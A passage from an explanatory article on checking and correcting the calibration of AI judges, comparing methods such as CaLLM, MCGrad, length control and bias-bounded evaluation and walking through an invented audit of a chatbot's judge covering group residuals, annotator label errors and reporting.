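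CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of the 14 combinations of dataset and group type, and the three exceptions were on the two smallest datasets. On RewardBench, with about 3,000 pairs, the raw judge's position error was already low (7.4%). CaLLM reduced it to 6.9%, while averaging over both orders reduced it to 6.1%. Naming the position groups lowered CaLLM's error to 4.7%. Other methods also had slightly lower error than CaLLM on family groups in RewardBench and in MT-Bench, which has 709 pairs, but only by about one standard error. On MT-Bench, CaLLM barely changed the family error (from 12.0% to 11.9%).

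The results were similar with an older judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, which had a much larger error on Arena. Its position error fell from 41% to 6.8%, and to 2.4% once the groups were named. CaLLM also worked with embeddings from a separate small model, so it suits judges available only through an API. Length errors were larger with those embeddings on all five datasets, perhaps because the judge's hidden states record length more directly.

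### The case against correcting

Correction takes labelled data and can add noise, so it isn't always worthwhile. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on nine datasets of tables, text and images, with 10 to 20 groups defined in each. It measured the worst group's calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE. Its largest language model had only 90 million parameters, so the study is now mainly of historical interest for language models, but its results on simpler models are still useful.

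On tabular data, models that were already well calibrated overall usually had small errors within groups too. For neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, multicalibration typically reduced worst-group error by 0.01 or less. Mortgage applications were an exception, with reductions of 0.03 to 0.05. On medical survey data, patching raised a neural network's worst-group error from 0.086 to 0.104 and lowered its accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%.

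Models with poor overall calibration benefited more. On the same medical data, patching reduced the worst-group error of a naive Bayes classifier from 0.287 to 0.104. But isotonic regression, which uses no group information and needs no tuning, reduced it to 0.122.

The patching algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments on text and images. For one network that detects tumours in tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression often helped here too. For a classifier of online comments, it reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.032, compared with 0.043 for patching.

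The loss of accuracy comes partly from dividing the data. A model that fits its training cases closely makes few errors on them, so the correction needs cases the model hasn't seen. Holding those cases back leaves fewer for training. On the mortgage data, the split that gave the best group calibration lowered accuracy by about two points.

Tax and colleagues found that isotonic regression was not competitive and that MCGrad improved group calibration without lowering predictive performance. They argue that both results contradict the earlier findings of Hansen and colleagues. On the same lists of groups that Hansen and colleagues used, isotonic regression reduced the error by 16%, compared with 54% for MCGrad.

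Part of the disagreement comes from how the papers measure error. Hansen and colleagues report the size of the largest error, while Tax and colleagues divide each group's error by its noise. Removing a small error from a very large group can therefore look like a huge improvement on Tax and colleagues' measure but a marginal one on Hansen and colleagues'. MCGrad also has protections against overfitting that the older algorithms lacked.

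How much group-by-group correction helps probably depends most on whether the system was trained on the outcomes it predicts. Training a model on past loans, with age and income among its features, already balances its residuals over those features. A prompted AI judge hasn't been trained on the votes it has to predict. In the CaLLM experiment, the raw judge had a log loss of 0.73 to 0.76 on the three largest datasets, which is worse than the 0.69 from always answering 0.5. It resembles the badly calibrated models that Hansen and colleagues found easiest to improve, and its large length errors remained after Platt scaling, which shows that ordinary recalibration isn't always enough. But the warning from Hansen and colleagues still applies when there are only a few hundred votes, as the small gains on MT-Bench suggest.

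### Fixes for a single bias

Averaging a judge's scores over both orders, the remedy for position bias described earlier, needs no votes, but it doubles the number of calls and corrects no other error. In the CaLLM experiment, it reduced the error in Arena's position groups only from 16.1% to 8.2%, because the averaged scores were still poorly calibrated.

Newer judges need this remedy less. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured how many more verdicts changed when they swapped the answers than when they repeated the same prompt. The difference was at most 6 in 100 for five language models from 2026, compared with 21 and 37 for two models from 2024. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text, and found a clear position bias in all eight. Averaging over both orders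 changed these models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

Length control models how the judge's preference depends on the difference in length between two answers, then predicts what that preference would have been if both had been equally long. The method assumes that length should never matter, so it also removes any credit for length that people's votes justify. Multicalibration instead requires scores to match the votes at each relative length. In the CaLLM experiment, length control reduced the length error on RewardBench from 13.1% to 7.6%, but on PKU only from 22.5% to 21.2%.

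A bias can also change direction from one judge to another. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but all five judges from 2026 too often ruled against a better answer when it contained padding. A length correction fitted to an old judge could therefore push a new judge's scores in the wrong direction.

These tests also show what multicalibration can miss. Lukassen and colleagues added irrelevant cues to prompts, such as a claim that most people preferred the worse answer. One typed decision model, Perplexity Decider, had an ECE of only 0.07 on the original prompts, but this claim changed 26% of its verdicts beyond those expected to change by chance. Across the typed decision models, better calibration was not associated with less bias. A correction fitted to data without a misleading cue would give no protection when someone starts adding that cue.

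### A limit on bias without human labels

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) proposes a method that also relies on deliberate changes to the input. The method alters an answer in a way that shouldn't matter, such as its formatting, and measures how far the judge's scores move. It then shrinks all the scores towards a central value and adds random noise, with both amounts chosen so that such a change rarely moves the scores by more than a tolerance $t$.

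The shrinking does the essential work. Let $\Delta$ be the root mean square movement before the correction, and suppose the scores shrink to a fraction $k$ of their original spread. By Markov's inequality,

$$P(\text{movement} > t) \;\le\; \frac{k^2\Delta^2}{t^2} .$$

If $\Delta$ is 1 and the tolerance is 0.5, shrinking the scores to 5% of their spread keeps this probability to at most 1%. The guarantee holds even without noise, because the paper's formula sets only a maximum for the noise.

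Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on 500 difficult user questions. The new scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. They report most results with a tolerance of 0.5, but list it as 0.05 in their settings.

The method's main advantage is that it needs no human labels. Without labels, though, it can't be used to check whether a score is right, and Feuer and colleagues make no claim about accuracy. In the code and essay example, a judge that gives every comparison 0.7 would pass with no correction, because its scores never change with formatting, and it would keep both of its group errors. The guarantee covers only the tested batch of answers and the tested kinds of change, plus any unknown bias that moves the scores no more than those changes do.

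| Method | What it needs | What it can correct | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling or isotonic regression | labels | errors common to all cases with the same score | differences between groups |
| Averaging over both orders | a second call per pair | the effect of order | all other errors |
| Length control | scores and answer lengths | the judge's response to length, justified or not | all other errors |
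| Bias-bounded evaluation (Feuer and colleagues) | altered copies of the answers | large reactions to those alterations | scores that are wrong but stable |
| MCGrad (Tax and colleagues) | many labels and recorded features | group errors that the features reveal | errors unrelated to the features |
| CaLLM | many labels and embeddings | group errors that the embeddings reveal | errors that the embeddings don't reveal |

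A developer could combine some of these methods by first averaging over both orders, which removes position bias without using any votes, and then using the votes to correct errors related to length or subject. The CaLLM experiment applied each method separately, so it doesn't show how much combining them would help.

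## An audit for masked miscalibration, worked from start to finish

Suppose a company's chatbot answers questions about code, medicine and other subjects. An AI judge scores each answer by estimating the probability that it is correct. A small team has to find out whether the company can rely on these scores, and it can afford about 4,000 labels. All the numbers in this example are invented.

### Fixing the outcome and drawing the sample

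The team first writes down what counts as correct and who decides. A code answer is correct if it passes a set of tests, and any other answer is correct if a trained annotator with reference sources says so. The team also decides that an error of up to 5 points in a group won't change how it uses the judge. It sets this tolerance before seeing the results because otherwise it might pick one that the judge happens to meet.

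Vague instructions cause disagreements unrelated to the answers. *Thomson* (2026) recommends checking draft instructions against a list of common gaps before using any expert time on them. Annotators also need a way to reject bad questions. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts could discard unclear or invalid questions, and each expert's set of 200 included 15 control items. The team should count discarded cases by group, because if a group loses many, its remaining cases are no longer a random sample.

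The sample has to come from the answers the judge will score in practice, not from a benchmark or a file of complaints. The team draws 4,000 answers at random, one per prompt, and gets 1,600 about code, 800 about medicine and 1,600 about everything else.

If medicine made up only 5% of use, a random sample of 4,000 answers would contain about 200 medical ones. The team could instead label 800 medical answers and 3,200 others. Medicine's standard error would fall from 3.5 to 1.7 points, while the overall standard error would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71. Medicine would make up 20% of this sample, so overall figures should weight each medical answer by $0.05/0.20=0.25$ and each other answer by $0.95/0.80\approx1.19$. With the residuals found below, the unweighted average bias would be zero, when the true figure is about +2 points.

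A group such as "long prompts" can contain answers with different weights $w_i$. The noise level that Guy and colleagues use then becomes

$$\sigma_g=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g} w_i^2\,s_i(1-s_i)}}{\sum_{i\in g} w_i}.$$

Oversampling small groups too heavily can make the overall estimate less accurate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, used 200 labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on a benchmark, after dividing its answers into groups of very unequal size by the model's stated confidence. The typical error was 4.56 points when each group got the same number of labels, compared with 2.46 when labels were allocated in proportion to group size.

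### Naming the groups and tabulating the residuals

Before looking at any residuals, the team names three main groups (code, medicine and everything else) and two small subgroups of everything else (law and answers in Welsh). In each main group, half the scores are 0.62 and half are 0.82, which gives two score bands and a mean of 0.72. The residuals below are in percentage points.

| Group | Cases | Outcome rate | Residual at 0.62 | Residual at 0.82 | Whole group | Standard error |
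|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1,600 | 0.80 | +8 | +8 | +8 | 1.0 |
| Medicine | 800 | 0.60 | −8 | −16 | −12 | 1.7 |
| The rest | 1,600 | 0.70 | −4 | 0 | −2 | 1.1 |
| All | 4,000 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The group residuals cancel when weighted by size: $0.4\times8-0.2\times12-0.4\times2=0$. They also cancel within each band, so average bias and ECE are both zero. The Brier score is 0.192, and the group errors contribute only 0.006 of it.

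Code is about eight standard errors from zero and medicine about seven, so chance can't explain either. The 95% interval for the rest runs from about −4 to 0, within the tolerance, so the team can leave those scores alone. The lower band of the rest is 2.3 standard errors from zero, short of the Bonferroni threshold of 2.6 for the table's six cells.

### Searching one half and confirming on the other

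To look for groups that nobody named, the team splits the 4,000 answers at random into halves and fits a small regression tree to the residuals in one half. The tree suggests two groups: 100 medical answers that state a dose, with a mean residual of −30 points, and 150 answers to long prompts among the rest, with a mean residual of −10 points.

The team writes down both subgroup definitions and applies them to the other half. The 100 dose answers have a mean residual of −22 points (standard error 5), and the 150 answers to long prompts have a mean residual of −2 points (standard error about 4). The team keeps the dose subgroup and drops the long-prompt subgroup.

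### What if the labels are wrong?

The judge may be passing incorrect medical answers, but the residual for medicine could also arise because annotators are failing correct ones. Annotators' mistakes distort an outcome rate just as a judge's mistakes distort a pass rate. If annotators accept a share $a$ of the correct answers and a share $b$ of the incorrect ones, and the true rate is $\theta$, the observed rate is $r=a\,\theta+b\,(1-\theta)$.

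If annotators reject one correct medical answer in six and never accept a wrong one, a true rate of 0.72 shows up as $0.72\times\tfrac56=0.60$. The judge would be right on average, the table above would look the same, and "correcting" the scores would introduce a 12-point error.

If $a$ and $b$ were the same in every group, label errors would shrink the differences between the groups' outcome rates by a factor of $a-b$, but couldn't create a difference where none existed. Label errors can therefore explain the gap between code and medicine only if label quality differs between the groups, and there is good evidence that it often does.

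*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) rechecked a popular multiple-choice benchmark and estimated that 6.49% of its questions contained errors. In virology, 57% of the questions examined contained errors, and about 30% had the wrong answer in the key.

The same problem affects Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) could confirm only 668 of them as originally published. Among the questions that failed this check, reviewers found the reference answer wrong for 37% in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they mostly couldn't tell whether it was wrong. Repairing the questions and answers raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on the repaired items from 14% to 52% and lowered its calibration error from 63 to 28 on a scale of 0 to 100. More than half of the apparent miscalibration on those items therefore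 came from flaws in the exam. On the full set of text questions, calibration error fell less, from 45 to 36.

A medical benchmark suggests how large the effect could be in this audit. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to compute clinical risk scores from patient notes. At least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute, and using them understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 points. A perfectly calibrated judge of those models' answers would have appeared to overrate them by the same amount, which is more than the 12 points in the example. GPT-4 helped produce the labels, so their error rate doesn't show how often physicians make such mistakes.

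Label errors can also hide a judge's mistakes. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), members of the public judged medical answers from doctors and from an older language model. They found the model's answers about as valid as the doctors', even when physicians had rated those answers less accurate. If the annotators in the example are equally trusting, fewer than 60% of its medical answers are correct, and the judge's error is larger than 12 points.

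Differences between groups can come from how a company hires its annotators. In Wang, Zeng and colleagues' *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), one contractor's annotators compared answers in general, science and code tasks, while another contractor's annotators compared answers in multilingual tasks. The multilingual annotators more often called one answer only slightly better. The researchers suggest that their contractor's habits may explain this, but easier prompts might too.

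Discarding disputed cases doesn't solve the problem, because it removes more cases from some groups than from others. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) found that in loan data, filtering labels by a model's confidence removed real defaults at different rates across income groups. Discarding also makes labels look more reliable than they are. After Wang and colleagues dropped outlying votes and cases with large disagreements, the remaining votes had a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) calculated 0.39 from individual annotators' ratings for an earlier dataset in the same series.

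### Repeat labels

The cheapest check is to have a second annotator label some of the same answers independently. Suppose each annotator makes a random mistake with probability $\varepsilon$, whichever way the truth lies. Two annotators then disagree on a share $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ of the answers. If they disagree on 18% of the medical answers, $\varepsilon$ is 0.10, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives

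$$\theta=\frac{r-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}=\frac{0.60-0.10}{0.80}=0.625 .$$

Random mistakes would therefore account for only 2.5 of the 12 points. They pull every outcome rate towards one half, but they would have to be far more common than this to make a rate of 0.72 look like 0.60.

Collecting repeat labels won't reveal mistakes that annotators share. If all the annotators learned the same outdated guideline, they will agree and be wrong. AI models that supply labels can also share mistakes. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two AI judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. Individual judges rejected 25–29% of answers that were valid but different from the expected one, compared with about 5% of ordinary correct answers. If such judges supplied the labels, measured accuracy on a group of questions with several valid answers would be too low.

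Disagreement between judges still helps find difficult cases. When those two AI judges disagreed about whether an answer was right, human annotators disagreed 27% of the time, about eight times as often as when the judges agreed.

### Expert relabelling

To detect shared mistakes, the team needs people who know more than the annotators. It asks physicians to relabel 100 of the 480 medical answers marked correct and 100 of the 320 marked incorrect, chosen at random. The physicians see neither the first label nor the judge's score. They overturn 5 of the "correct" labels and 15 of the "incorrect" ones, so the revised outcome rate is

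$$0.60\times0.95+0.40\times0.15=0.63 .$$

Revising the labels shrinks the residual from −12 to −9 points. The standard error rises to about 2.4 points because the revision uses 200 expert labels, and the 95% interval runs from −14 to −4. Label errors caused a quarter of the apparent error, and the judge seems to have caused the rest.

Instead of choosing cases at random, Ye and colleagues sent physicians 50 cases with the largest disagreements between the original labels and recomputed ones. The physicians agreed with 20% of the original labels and 74% of the recomputed ones. This is an efficient way to find bad labels, but because the cases were selected for disagreement, the 20% is a poor estimate of how often physicians would agree with the original labels across the whole benchmark.

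*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) offers another way to choose which cases experts should label. A judge can be unsure because experts disagree, which more labels can't change, or because it lacks knowledge. In a test on human disagreements, ranking cases by the judge's lack of knowledge removed 83% more error than ranking them by total uncertainty, for the same number of expert labels. Choosing the cases with the fewest existing labels worked just as well.

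Some questions have no single right label. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts each made 1,050 ratings of conversations and sometimes reasonably disagreed. The paper therefore compares the AI's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other. In a calibration audit, the team could define the outcome as the verdict of a randomly chosen expert.

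### Cases that anyone can check

To check answers without relying on anyone's opinion, the team compares the 100 dose answers in the confirmation half with published dosing tables. It finds 52 correct, where the annotators had accepted 50. The residual is now −20 points, so annotators' mistakes can't explain it. This check doesn't cover medical answers that have no published table, which might be easier or harder for the judge.

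Code needs the same scrutiny, because weak tests pass faulty programs and make the judge's scores look too low. The team writes stricter tests for 200 of the programs that passed, and 4 of those programs fail. If the programs that the original tests rejected were all faulty, the outcome rate falls from 0.80 to 0.784 and the residual from +8 to about +6 points, with a standard error of 1.2.

Software can suggest whether the judge or the labels are at fault, but it can't replace the physicians. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested one such diagnostic in *KAISEN*, using artificial patient data in which they knew the cause of every gap. It was right in all 144 controlled cases. But when they gave it the wrong list of features, it identified none of the 48 gaps that came from the model, and it gave no warning. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a check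 that found which group of images had biased labels and in which direction, though the signal weakened when the researchers erased that group's labels completely.

A team with neither experts nor checkable cases should report the residual as a disagreement between the judge and the annotators and leave open which of them is wrong.

### Working with partial or indirect labels

Sometimes a team has only one kind of label. Users might confirm that an answer worked, for example, but say nothing when it didn't. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show that one can still estimate group errors from a random sample of correct answers and a separate unlabelled sample. Let $\pi$ be the overall share of correct answers, and let $c(x)$ be 1 for cases in the group and 0 otherwise. Then

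$$\mathbb{E}[\,c(x)(y-s)\,]=\pi\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x)\mid y=1\,]-\mathbb{E}[\,c(x)\,s\,].$$

The formula works because $c(x)\,y$ is zero for every incorrect answer, so that part needs only the correct ones, and the other part doesn't involve outcomes. Restricting $c$ to cases at a given score level lets one check each level separately.

With the original labels in the example, medicine accounts for 480 of the 2,880 correct answers (one sixth) and 20% of all answers. The estimate is $0.72\times\tfrac16-0.20\times0.72=-0.024$. Dividing by medicine's 20% share gives −0.12, the same residual as before, and the calculation doesn't require any answers to be labelled incorrect.

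The method depends heavily on $\pi$. If the team believed that 76% of all answers were correct instead of 72%, it would estimate −9 points for medicine and +12 for code. The confirmed answers also have to be a random sample of the correct ones. If programmers report success more readily than patients do, the method will underestimate the number of correct answers in medicine.

Futami and Ishida also cover the case of two unlabelled batches whose overall rates of correct answers are known. Suppose 90% of the answers in the first batch and 50% in the second are correct, and medicine makes up 17.86% of the first and 22.62% of the second. Solving two equations shows that medicine makes up 16.67% of correct answers and 28.57% of incorrect ones. At an overall rate of 0.72, this again gives a rate of 0.60 for medicine. The calculation assumes that the batches differ only by a label shift, which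 could easily be false if different models wrote the answers in each.

If annotators state a probability instead of a verdict, the team can use it in place of $y$, but any bias in these probabilities directly biases the residuals.

Futami and Ishida recreated these situations in four tabular datasets by hiding the true labels. Estimates from positive-only data and from paired batches mostly stayed close to those from full labels. A related method using confidence values for correct cases only was sometimes inaccurate, probably because another model had supplied the values. A patching algorithm based on the estimates could reduce group errors, even in models trained on full labels. The tests used known overall rates, so they probably show the methods at their best.

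A second AI judge is another source of cheap labels, but someone has to measure its error rates first. Choi and colleagues calculated how many human labels this takes compared with labelling the answers directly. Even if its calls were free and unlimited, the second judge saved human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings of models on one benchmark and in none on another. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it checked GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct labelling to reach the same precision. In *The RAT* (2026), large numbers of labels from an error-prone judge likewise couldn't replace even a modest number of human labels.

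### Correcting, restricting and repeating

The team then raises the judge's scores for code by 6 points and checks the new scores on fresh answers. With so few groups, it doesn't need a tool like MCGrad. For dosing questions, it stops using the judge and looks up the answers in the dosing tables.

The other medical answers are harder to decide. Lowering all their scores by 9 points would be too much, because the dose answers, a quarter of the medical ones, account for most of the error. Without them, the average is

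$$\frac{-9\times800+20\times200}{600}\approx-5\ \text{points},$$

and the uncertainty is large enough to include zero. The team therefore has a person review these answers until it has more expert labels.

The company needs to repeat the audit whenever it changes the judge, its prompt, the chatbot or the labelling rules. If only the mix of questions changes and the error within each group stays the same, the team can reweight the revised residuals instead of collecting new labels. For example, if the company had left the scores alone and medicine had then doubled to 40% of use, while code and the rest fell to 30% each, the team could calculate $0.3\times6.4-0.4\times9-0.3\times2$ and predict an average bias of about −2 points.

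Automatic alarms can help between audits, but they need tuning for each setting. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, false alarms and missed changes depended much more on which artificial patient group the alarm monitored than on the disease. A threshold that worked for one group therefore couldn't be relied on for another.

### When the outcomes come late

The same procedure works for a forecaster, except that labels can't be obtained on request. The auditor has to wait for the outcome of each forecast, and some outcomes are known sooner than others.

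Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events, such as product launches, a 30% chance of happening by the end of the year. The forecaster is well calibrated, and 30 of the events will happen, spread evenly over the year. By the end of June, 15 questions have resolved as "yes", and none can resolve as "no" until the end of December. Among the resolved questions, the outcome rate is 100% and the mean residual is +0.70. Counting the open questions as "no" is also misleading, because it gives a mean residual of −0.15.

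The example also includes 100 questions about whether something, such as a ceasefire, will last until the end of the year, each with a correct forecast of 70%. These questions can resolve early only as "no". By June, 15 have done so, with a mean residual of −0.70. An evaluator who looked only at resolved questions would find two large, opposite errors that cancel exactly, even though every forecast was correct.

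To avoid this, the evaluator should choose questions by deadline and wait until every deadline has passed. They should also use the forecast made at a fixed time before each deadline and treat all forecasts on the same event as a cluster.

A few questions may remain open even then, because of disputes or missing data. Choi and colleagues' bounds for unlabelled cases also apply here. If a share $p$ of a group has resolved with an outcome rate of $\mu$, the whole group's rate must lie between $p\mu$ and $p\mu+(1-p)$. Suppose 180 of 200 economics questions have resolved, 72 of them as "yes", and the average forecast was 0.50. The outcome rate for all 200 is then between 0.36 and 0.46, so the mean residual is between −0.14 and −0.04. The forecasts were too high on average, however the last 20 questions resolve. These bounds don't include sampling error, which the evaluator needs to add before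 drawing conclusions about future questions.

For the product launches in June, the same bounds run from 0.15 to 1, which is too wide to be useful. If the auditor waits for the outcomes, the developer may have replaced the forecaster by the time they arrive. Testing the new version on old questions isn't reliable either, because its training data may include the answers.

### Reporting the results

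The report should state the versions of the judge and chatbot, the labelling rule, the dates of the sample and how many groups the team examined. It should also list groups that were too small to assess. As Roy and colleagues point out, an audit may find no error because there is none, because it looked at the wrong features or because the group was too small, and readers can't tell which unless the report gives the group sizes.

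Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, leaves out groups with fewer than 25 cases and argues that every published rate needs a baseline beside it. In one comparison, the group that was worst off changed 73% of the time after an attempt to make a model fairer, but it also changed 58% of the time when the audit was rerun with a different random seed and sample. Because a rerun alone can change which group looks worst off, the table below gives an interval with each residual and doesn't rank the groups.

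Residuals are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Group | Labelled cases | Residual, original labels | Residual after label check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 4,000 | 0 (−1 to +1) | about 0 | not used to judge any group |
| Code | 1,600 | +8 (+6 to +10) | +6 (+4 to +9) | raise scores by 6 points |
| Medicine | 800 | −12 (−15 to −9) | −9 (−14 to −4) | human review |
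| Doses (part of medicine, found by search) | 100 | −22 (−32 to −12) | −20 (−30 to −10) | replace the judge with dosing tables |
| The rest | 1,600 | −2 (−4 to 0) | not checked | no change |
| Law (part of the rest) | 40 | −7 (−22 to +8) | not checked | too few to judge; label more |
| Welsh (part of the rest) | 9 | not reported | not checked | too few to judge; label more |
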